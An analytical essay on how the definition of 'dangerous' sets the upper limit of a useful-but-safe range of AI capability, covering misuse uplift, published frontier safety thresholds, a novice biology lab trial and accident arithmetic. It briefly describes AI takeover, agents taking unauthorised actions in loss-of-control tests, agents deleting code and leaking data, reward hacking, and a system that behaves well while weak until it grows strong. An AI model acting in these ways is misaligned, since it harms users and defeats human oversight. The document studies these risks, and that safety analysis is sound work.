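# How the Meaning of "Dangerous" Sets the Upper Limit on Useful but Safe AI

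## The range between useful and dangerous AI, and what its upper edge is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more useful as they become more capable, but at some point they may also become dangerous. Many plans for advanced AI rely on a useful-but-safe range of capability, in which a system is strong enough to do very valuable work but too weak, or too well contained, to do unacceptable harm. The lower edge of this range is the least capability at which a system can do the intended work. The upper edge is the highest capability at which a system, and every weaker one, still counts as safe.

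The upper edge of the range depends on what "dangerous" means. People who fear that terrorists will use AI to build a weapon draw the line in a different place from people who fear that AI systems will take power from humanity. Both lines shift with how much harm counts as dangerous, what probability of that harm people will accept, and how well the world around the system is defended.

### Why anyone wants such a range

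The case for using AI in this range is mostly that safety work needs more labour. Few people work on making AI safe, and they work at human speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that AI systems should do much of this work. They could carry out alignment research, which aims to make a system's motives and behaviour what its developers intend, help to forecast risks, and help to check whether rival developers are keeping an agreement to slow down. They could also repair insecure software and speed up the development of diagnostics and vaccines, so that an attack by people or machines would do less damage.

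The same labour can also build stronger AI. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which AI systems speed up the creation of more capable successors, and another in which they speed up the work of making those successors safe. He hopes the second loop can keep pace with the first, or slow it down. A range that developers cross in a few weeks would be of little use for this, even if it covered a large gain in capability. Carlsmith's later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that time matters even if AI systems do all the alignment research, because they also need time at each stage. He works at the AI developer Anthropic, but the essay gives his own views. *AI for AI safety* had suggested the "sweet spot" as one possible place to slow down. This is his version of the range, and it ends where AI systems could disempower humanity. He saw no decisive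 argument for slowing down there rather than earlier.

Some people reject the premise of the plan because they think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until human researchers have made radical progress on alignment. On that view, the range is empty, at least for the most important work.

### The two edges, stated formally

How capable an AI must be to be useful depends on the work. Tidying a spreadsheet takes far less capability than designing a drug trial, and a system might be able to help governments negotiate long before it could do original alignment research. The lower edge of the range, *L*, is the lowest capability at which a system does a given piece of work well enough to be worth using.

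The upper edge needs four inputs. The first is a notion of danger, *d*, which is the kind of harm that the limit is meant to prevent. Then come a severity level, *S*, such as a thousand deaths, and a risk tolerance, *t*, such as one chance in ten thousand per year. The last input is the surroundings, *E*: the defences, security, institutions and users among which the model operates. Let *R*(*c*) be the yearly probability that a system of capability *c*, in surroundings *E*, causes harm of kind *d* at least as large as *S*. The upper edge *U* is then

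*U* = the largest *c* such that *R*(*c*′) ≤ *t* for every *c*′ ≤ *c*.

The condition on weaker systems matters when risk does not rise steadily with capability. The risk of accidents, for example, may first fall and then rise as capability grows. The useful-but-safe range runs from *L* to *U*. If *L* is greater than *U*, there is no such range, because every system that can do the work is already past the limit.

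A toy example shows this dependence. Its five models, numbered from least to most capable, have the following yearly probabilities of harm (the figures are invented).

| Model | Misuse, 100+ deaths, open to anyone | Misuse, 100,000+ deaths, open to anyone | Misuse, 100+ deaths, vetted users only | Takeover, 100+ deaths, open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0% |
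| 3 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 6% | 2% | 0.8% | 3% |

The upper edge can move without any change to the models. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent a year, it is model 2 in the first column. Counting only much larger disasters moves it to model 3, as does keeping the original severity level but restricting access. Counting only takeover moves it to model 4. If the work needs at least model 3, the first column leaves no useful-but-safe range, while the last column leaves models 3 and 4. Raising the tolerance to 1 percent would bring model 3 into the first column's range.

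Other industries already write down pairs of *S* and *t*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can yet estimate *R* for an AI model with comparable confidence, so the paper recommends using the tolerable level of risk to set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A developer or regulator should first decide how much risk is tolerable, then trace the pathways by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance.

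Koessler and her co-authors observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. This can put the limit too low, because would-be attackers may have no access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences. The limit can also be too high, because companies often leave out a safety margin for the chance that a test understated what a model can do or that a safeguard will fail, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework low marks for stating its risk tolerance without probabilities. The framework does define severe harm, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the terms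 above, OpenAI has published an *S* but no *t*, and the formula needs both to give an upper edge.

### Four notions of danger

Of the four inputs, the notion of danger causes the most confusion, because people with different notions use the same word.

- Misuse: a system is dangerous if it makes people who intend harm much more likely to succeed than they would be with the tools they already have.
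- Accident: a system is dangerous if its errors can cause serious harm that nobody intended.
- Autonomous action: a system is dangerous if it can obtain resources, run copies of itself and get around obstacles without human help.
- Takeover: a system is dangerous if it has some course of action that would, with non-trivial probability, remove humanity's control over its future.

Suppose an AI assistant handles email and payments for a small firm. It can imitate any customer's writing style, it occasionally pays an invoice to the wrong account, and it stops working when the firm cancels its subscription. If the severity level is low, say a loss of ten thousand dollars, a bank's fraud department might well call the assistant dangerous because a swindler could misuse it to write convincing requests for money. The firm's accountant would call it dangerous because it misdirects payments. Someone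 looking for autonomous action would call it safe because it cannot pay for its own computers or keep itself running, and it would hardly count as dangerous under the takeover notion. If the severity level is raised to a thousand deaths, the assistant is probably safe under all four notions.

The boundaries between these notions of danger are partly a matter of convention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts unreliable systems and loss of human control under one heading, "malfunctions", and deliberate misuse under another. That grouping makes sense for a survey of causes but is less helpful for setting an upper limit, because a system far too weak to escape human control can still kill a patient with bad advice.

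### What a single scale leaves out

The formal statement treats capability as one number, as does Carlsmith's model from an earlier essay in the same series. In that model, each developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful system it can build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the capability frontier within the safety range.

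John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to this picture in the comments on *AI for AI safety*. He could accept the single scale as a toy model, as long as people remembered it was one. The "safety range" bothered him more, because safety depends on much besides the AI's capability. The term might refer to the most capable AI that a company could safely deploy if it did everything right by the best current understanding, though he thought no company of more than about ten people had ever done that in a new field. It might instead refer to what the company could safely deploy given how well its staff actually coordinate, or to what it will in fact aim for and survive. These three limits could differ widely. He also asked whose range mattered, since humanity's survival depends on every developer's, and doubted it made sense to treat the frontier and the safety range as separate quantities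 when most actions affect both.

Carlsmith conceded much of this but kept the model. He pointed out that a footnote to the earlier essay already listed many of the omissions, including the many dimensions of capability, the different probabilities and severities of failure, and the possibility that a developer able to proceed safely may still choose an unsafe way. He had tried more complicated versions and decided against them. He agreed that the two quantities are not independent, but he still found it natural to think of risk as rising with capability and of safety work as having to keep up. He thought the choice of model was otherwise largely a matter of taste.

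The formal statement addresses part of Wentworth's complaint. The security and institutions in *E* include the developer's own, so his three readings correspond to three different surroundings: an ideal company, a realistically disorganised one, and the one that exists. Each has its own upper edge, so a claim that a model "can be deployed safely" is incomplete unless it specifies which company is deploying it. Only the third is relevant to a decision about a real release, whereas a published limit that assumes flawless monitoring applies only to the ideal company.

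The assumption that systems can be ranked on a single scale is harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report* calls current systems "jagged", meaning that they excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. One model may be better at chemistry than another but worse at persuasion. Neither is then weaker overall, so "every weaker system" does not define a clear set. This can be fixed by describing each system by a list of abilities and calling one system weaker than another only if it is no better at anything. The upper edge is then a boundary in a space with one dimension for each ability, rather than a point on a scale. Carlsmith takes the same approach in a footnote, restating the aim as avoiding unsafe regions of that space.

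In *Bounded AI might be viable*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz calls the region between useful and dangerous capability profiles a "Goldilocks Zone" and proposes aiming for it by building systems that are strong only where their work requires it. One example is a laboratory assistant that searches the literature for drug candidates and tests them, but has little grasp of human psychology and could not copy itself to another computer. The range might therefore contain some specialised systems even if it contains no general-purpose ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is already very useful and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

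How far this range extends depends on whether an AI can have the useful abilities without the harmful ones. Mateusz calls fields where this is not possible high-risk, and includes medical research and software for life-critical systems among them. A programmer good enough to secure a hospital's network, for example, knows a lot about how to break into it. The early-2025 evidence that the abilities can be separated is also weaker than it looks, because it consists largely of odd failures in general models, and Mateusz acknowledges that such gaps may close. Giving a model tools and letting it act in many steps can also add abilities, and monitoring its reasoning can remove some, so the abilities measured in the model alone may differ from those of the deployed system.

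### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*R* also depends on a system's propensities, which a list of its abilities doesn't include. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and propensities as the behaviours it tends to display in real use, with ordinary instructions and safety mechanisms in place. For example, a model may be able to forge a signature but almost never do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction.

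Propensities call for a different kind of measurement. In the standard model for tests of ability, the chance of success on a task keeps rising with ability. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that with a propensity one can have too much as well as too little. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

*P*(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

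Here θ is the strength of the system's propensity, and *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest strengths that suit the task. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, *a* sets its steepness, and *A* scales the peak to 1. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. An extremely reckless system gambles on the $500, and even a slightly over-cautious one may take the $10. A system in between, such as one that picks the option with the highest average payoff, does well.

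The team tested this on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one tendency or its opposite. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities together with capabilities predicted it better than either did alone. The tendencies were mild: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to make assertions about things the system does not know. It is an open question whether the method would work for a tendency to deceive, which a system might have reason to hide during a test.

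Two systems with the same abilities can carry different risks, so a developer that trusts its measurements of propensity can set a higher limit than one that does not. A limit based on capability alone ignores good behaviour. This is prudent if nobody can tell whether the behaviour is reliable, but if it is reliable, the limit may needlessly rule out useful systems.

A dangerous tendency also causes harm only if the AI has an opportunity to act on it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) counts a loss of control only when an AI agent takes an unauthorised action, the action changes something outside the agent, and no safeguard stops the change. Forbidden plans and blocked attempts therefore do not count. The researchers ran 1,800 trials, varying the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints on the agent and the opportunity to do something unsafe. Violations occurred only when the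 constraints were weakened and the agent had an opportunity it could act on, and they stopped when the researchers restored the constraints.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes this as evidence that the agent's disposition and its environment are separate factors, and criticises existing tests for conflating them. Most tests report a single violation rate, and few distinguish attempts that the environment blocked from those that succeeded. An agent that always tries to break out and always fails would then get the same score as one that never tries. Both are safe in that environment, but the score doesn't show what the first would do in a less secure one.

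## Danger as help to people who intend harm

The argument for defining danger by misuse is that very little has to go wrong for harm to occur. People who want to poison strangers or shut down a hospital's computers already exist. An AI system could help them just by answering their questions well, even if it had no goals of its own and could not act alone. The harm can also begin as soon as the model is available, whereas a system that took power for itself would need both the ability and some reason to use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, similarly says that a model can be dangerous while doing what its user asks.

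Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, note that what counts as misuse depends on one's values, and they focus on cases that most people would condemn. They cite examples that already existed in 2023, including automated fraud, fake pornographic images of real people, and drug-discovery software that can identify new toxins. A group that used AI to seize a government would also be misusing it, though that danger is more like an AI takeover than like these examples.

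Developers' limits cover much less than this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger only if there is a plausible path to severe harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of about 2021. In practice, this leaves two kinds of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks.

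### Uplift and the tools people already have

Uplift is how much using the AI raises a person's chance of causing a given harm, compared with using the tools already available. Marginal risk is the total of these increases across everyone who might try. The comparison is necessary because almost any source of information helps an attacker a little. If any help at all made a source dangerous, chemistry textbooks and search engines would count as dangerous. A model that recites a published poison recipe gives almost no uplift to someone who could find the recipe in a minute.

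Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year (the figures are invented). The expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If an AI model raises each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one a decade. The uplift is tenfold and the marginal risk is 0.09 attacks a year. If society will accept an extra 0.05 attacks a year, this model exceeds the upper limit. It would stay within the limit if only 100 people had the intent, or if the model only doubled each person's chance.

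Even with the model's help, nearly everyone in this example fails, and there is about a 90 percent chance that none of the 1,000 people succeeds in a given year. A test in which most novices fail therefore doesn't show that a model is safe if enough people want to do harm and the harm is large. The number of people who try may also grow, because people are more likely to attempt an attack that looks feasible. If 5,000 people tried with the same model, the expected number of attacks would be 0.5 a year.

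The answer also depends on which existing tools the model is compared with. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with what novices could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date makes it easier to notice a large increase in risk that builds up through small ones. If each new model raised an attacker's chances by 30 percent over the model before it, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would multiply the chances by almost fourteen. However, a model can count as dangerous by the standards of 2021 even when withholding it would achieve little because equally capable models are already free to download. Today's tools are therefore the better comparison for deciding on a single release, while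 an older baseline is better for judging how AI as a whole has changed the risk.

### The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI has two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. It reaches "Critical" when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then also apply safeguards during development, and halt further development until it has specified them. Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, which it labels CB-1 and CB-2 in model reports such as *Claude Fable 5*.

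| Limit | Who gets the help | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model operates the equipment itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the most serious class of agents on the US government's list; or completing the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
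| OpenAI, cyber, High | Anyone running cyber operations | Removing the bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a broad goal | Finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them; or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets |
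| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then deploying, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Designing and deploying a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |

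Small differences in wording can change whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry requires only that a novice can create the threat, while Anthropic's CB-1 also requires that the novice can deploy it. A model that could guide a novice through making a toxin, but not through spreading it, would therefore exceed OpenAI's limit but not Anthropic's. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber hardly concerns uplift, since the model does the work itself. It is closer to a limit on autonomous action, although a person with bad intentions may well set the goal.

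The wording of a threshold can also change while the models stay the same. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to fit the threat it had in mind more closely, according to its log of policy changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late October the April 2025 thresholds still applied, and under them OpenAI judged a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to be at the Critical level for cyber.

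OpenAI released Terra anyway, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at that level. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the company's own example of a task for Terra is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. A model past a capability threshold can therefore still be useful but safe as long as its safeguards work, and the release implies that OpenAI believes Terra's do.

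### Novices and expert teams

CSIS pictures each harmful outcome as a gate at the top of a ladder. The rungs are what an attacker needs, such as expertise, money, materials, equipment and a way to deliver the weapon. A novice starts near the bottom, while a state laboratory starts with most of the rungs already in place. An AI model adds some rungs for both, but the same rungs may take one attacker to the gate and leave the other far below it.

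Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 fell between the two groups. Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 capabilities, so on the novice standard it needed strong safeguards. The company judged that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Someone who counts any significant help to such attackers as dangerous would put the limit below Mythos 5, while someone who adopts the CB-2 wording would put it above. Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

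Both companies treat help to novices as the lower threshold and help to experts as the higher one, but they pair novices with known weapons and experts with new ones. For the same weapon, experts are easier to help, because they need less help and use it better. An expert notices when a model suggests the wrong reagent and asks again, whereas a beginner may spend a week on it. Models may therefore be useful to professional biologists while still weak and error-prone, long before they are much use to amateurs.

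Recent work on viruses that infect bacteria fits this pattern. CSIS reports that researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for such viruses, built and tested nearly 300, and obtained 16 that worked. They needed specially adapted models, computer filtering, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A novice with the same models could have generated genomes but would have had no way to tell which ones worked.

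Which group matters more depends on how many people are in it and how much damage they could do. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 novices, ten expert teams each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per year. Each group then accounts for 0.01 expected attacks a year. A model that doubles the teams' chances adds 0.01, while one that multiplies the novices' chances by ten adds 0.09. By number of attacks, the second model is nine times worse. But if an expert team's new weapon would kill a hundred times as many people as a novice's known one, the first model is about eleven times worse by expected deaths.

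### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Much of the evidence on uplift comes from tests of what a model knows, or of what people can write with its help. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. When success is common, the ratio of odds overstates how much more likely success is. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 percent with AI, which is 2.7 times the chance. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a planning exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude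 without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

A good plan doesn't give someone laboratory skills, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

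The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so.

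The AI group did better on some finer measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval is wide, running from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

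The models' mistakes explain part of this. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often proposed wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to avoid contaminating them. Over the weeks, participants with access to AI became less confident in it, while those without access became more convinced that it would have helped.

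The trial rules out less than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but only 5 or 6 percent of participants finished, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, including obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps into one project, so even the participants who finished were still a long way from having a weapon.

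The age of the models is a larger limitation. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. Developers have since replaced all of these. Wrong DNA sequences are the sort of error that later models can correct, and Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that already make fewer of them. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. If the trial had found a large uplift, one could reasonably assume that newer models provide at least as much, but its failure to find one doesn't justify assuming that newer models provide little. The trial is fairly good evidence that the leading models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

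### Treating a model as dangerous because nobody can rule it out

Developers sometimes add protections before they have evidence that a model has reached the threshold for being dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company called this a "precautionary decision". The model had done well enough in tests that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic science background.

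The laboratory trial, whose participants had access to the same generation of Claude, is consistent with Anthropic's claim. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out significant uplift, and the trial didn't rule it out either. An uplift of 2.6 times, near the top of the trial's range, would raise the expected number of attacks in the example from 0.01 to 0.026 a year. Anthropic's policy gives no figure for "significant" uplift, so whether that much help qualifies is a matter of judgement.

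Under a precautionary designation, the developer sets the upper limit where the highest plausible estimate of the risk, rather than the best estimate, exceeds the tolerance. This lowers the limit, and poorer tests lower it further. Better tests can raise it without any change to the model or its safeguards, if they show that the model does not provide the feared uplift.

Tests can also confirm that a model is as dangerous as its developer feared. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cybersecurity. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that the score of OpenAI's models on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could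 not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After further tests, it concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached that level.

This caution hinders honest users. Anderljung and Hazell use the term Misuse-Use Tradeoff for the problem that a restriction may prevent more legitimate use than misuse. When they wrote, OpenAI's image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. An equally crude filter for biology would block vaccine researchers, whose work is one of the reasons to want capable AI. They think restrictions on capabilities are justified where the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can be narrowly targeted. A precautionary limit on help with biological weapons easily meets the first condition, but whether it meets the third depends on how well a filter can distinguish vaccine researchers from people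 who intend harm.

Anthropic seems to have been less cautious about CB-2 than about CB-1. Doubt was enough for it to add protections to Opus 4, but it judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold while acknowledging considerable doubt. There is a case for either approach, but they lead to different limits. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urges Anthropic to develop new tests for CB-2 with third parties and to run more tests with human participants. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026.

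### Whether knowledge is what attackers lack

Critics of the misuse definition object that a lack of knowledge is rarely what stops an attacker. A model can explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply centrifuges or uranium. Anderljung and Hazell note that the export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict access to the chemicals, not to information about their toxicity or how to make them. If materials and practical skill are the real obstacles, a very knowledgeable model may add little risk, and limiting what it knows would give up useful work for almost no gain in safety.

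A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Let *k* be the chance that a would-be attacker acquires the necessary know-how, and *m* the chance that everything else then works out, including materials, equipment and avoiding the police. The chance of a successful attack is

*P* = *k* × *m*.

If AI raises *k* from 0.1 to 0.5, *P* becomes five times larger for any nonzero *m*. Scarce materials keep the risk low, but AI can still multiply it. The objection is much stronger if *k* is already high. If someone has an 80 percent chance of acquiring the know-how unaided, even a perfect adviser can raise *P* by at most a quarter, because *k* cannot exceed 1.

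So the main question is how much know-how attackers already have, and whether AI can supply what is missing. The laboratory trial gives the objection some support. Its participants could look up almost anything, yet few of them made a virus, with or without AI, so they probably lacked practical skill more than facts. But in one important case, practical skill was less of a barrier than the researchers had expected. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, a task that specialists usually learn from a mentor.

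The objection is also weaker for attackers who already have the materials. A disgruntled scientist with a well-equipped laboratory may lack only expertise in a neighbouring field. CB-2 is written for cases like this, since it concerns weapons for which scarce human expertise is the main barrier. AI may also raise *m*, for example by helping a state to procure equipment or hide its activities. OpenAI's Critical level for biology also covers a model that operates the laboratory equipment itself, so that practical skill no longer matters.

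The objection largely fails for cyberattacks. The target, the tools and the attack are all digital, so a model that can explain how to break into a system can often do it too. CSIS gives this as one reason AI threats have become real sooner in cyber than in other fields. A general-purpose model is therefore likely to reach the misuse limit first in cyber. In biology, an amateur with exact instructions must still find the materials and learn to do the work by hand.

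## Danger as accidents

Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, but a great deal of harm is accidental. An accident here means harm that neither the user nor the developer intended and that requires no hostile aim in the system. For example, a company might ask an AI agent, a system that takes actions rather than only answering questions, to tidy its customer records, and the agent might delete them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, lists news reports of agents deleting companies' code and leaking sensitive information.

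In AI research, the idea of danger as accidents usually starts from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, train a system carelessly or make other errors in building it. The paper sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong, and identifies five problems. A system may damage things that its objective doesn't mention. It may score well on the objective without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. People may be unable to check everything it does. It may break things while trying out new actions, or meet situations unlike those it trained on. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) illustrates the first problem with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective gives it no reason to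 avoid doing so.

This definition attributes accidents to faults in the design of the AI system. Later work found this too narrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the categories with real cases to find aspects of the failures that such frameworks neglect. An accident can also start in a badly configured network, a misunderstanding between two companies, or a supervisor who has stopped paying attention.

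### What safety engineering adds

Safety engineers have long studied accidents in which no single part fails badly. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents" and traced them to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for people to notice an error and correct it. He thought some accidents are inevitable in such systems, however good the safety devices are.

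Jackson expects the same of AI agents, because companies are adding fast and unpredictable software to systems that are already complex. Suppose a supplier renames a product, a hospital's purchasing agent treats it as discontinued, and a second agent buys an unsuitable substitute. If a pharmacist reviews orders every evening, the mistake can be corrected with a phone call. If the agents order, pay and update the treatment plans within a minute, the substitute may reach a patient.

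The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, including stepping in when the machine fails. But the operator now gets little practice at the work and has to watch for failures that rarely happen, so a more reliable machine is likely to leave the operator less prepared to step in.

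### Why a better system can cause larger losses

More capable systems usually make fewer mistakes on a given task, so one might expect the danger of accidents to fall as AI improves. Whether it does depends on how people use the systems. The expected loss from accidents in a year is

expected loss = actions delegated × failure rate × loss per failure.

Three invented systems show how these factors can pull in different directions.

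| System | Actions delegated per year | Failure rate | Loss per failure | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000 | 10% | $100 | $10,000 |
| Middling | 5,000 | 1% | $100 | $5,000 |
| Strong | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The middling system does five times as much work as the weak one, but its failure rate is a tenth as high, so its accident losses are half as large. The strong system's failure rate is a tenth of the middling system's, but its losses are 200 times as large because its owners give it 200 times as many actions and put ten times as much at stake in each. To match the middling system's losses, it would need a failure rate of one in 200,000.

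Suppose the owners will accept an expected loss of up to $8,000 a year. The middling system is within this limit, the weak one exceeds it, and the strong one far exceeds it. A system so incapable that nobody gives it any work is also within the limit, because it loses nothing. The acceptable capabilities therefore form two separate bands, one at the very bottom and one around the middling system. The upper edge, as defined earlier, requires every weaker system to be safe too, so it falls below the weak system and rules out the middling one, even though that is the safest of the three. A single number is misleading here, and a developer would do better to state both bands. If the owners accept a loss of up to $20,000 a year, the acceptable capabilities form one band, with its upper edge between the middling and strong systems.

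The strong system's extra ability doesn't cause these losses directly. If its owners gave it only the middling system's 5,000 actions, with $100 at stake in each, it would lose $500 a year, a tenth of what the middling system loses. An accident limit is therefore partly a limit on how much work people delegate. In practice, ability and delegation are hard to separate, because people build stronger systems to hand more work to them.

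Nick Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014), that greater intelligence makes dumb systems safer but may make smart ones more dangerous. He was describing a system that behaves well while it is weak because it is waiting until it is strong, whereas the accident version requires no scheming. In both cases, a long record of falling accident rates among weaker systems may be poor evidence of what happens once greater intelligence starts to increase the danger.

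Anthropic similarly considered Claude Mythos Preview both the best-aligned model it had released and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the company's report on the model. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and it tends to choose methods that people find harder to follow. People also have an incentive to supervise it less, because it then gets more done. These are the developer's judgements rather than measured accident rates, but they correspond closely to the factors in the formula.

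### How checking declines as reliability grows

The formula leaves out people who catch mistakes before they do harm. If people catch a fraction *q* of the failures, the relevant rate is that of uncaught failures, which is the failure rate multiplied by (1 − *q*). Suppose a system fails in 1 percent of its actions and a careful supervisor catches 95 percent of the failures. Then 0.05 percent of actions go wrong unnoticed. Now suppose a better system fails in only 0.1 percent of its actions, but its supervisor, who sees 999 good results for each bad one, begins to skim and catches only 40 percent of the failures. Then 0.06 percent of actions go wrong unnoticed, which is slightly more than before, and the better system probably takes many more actions.

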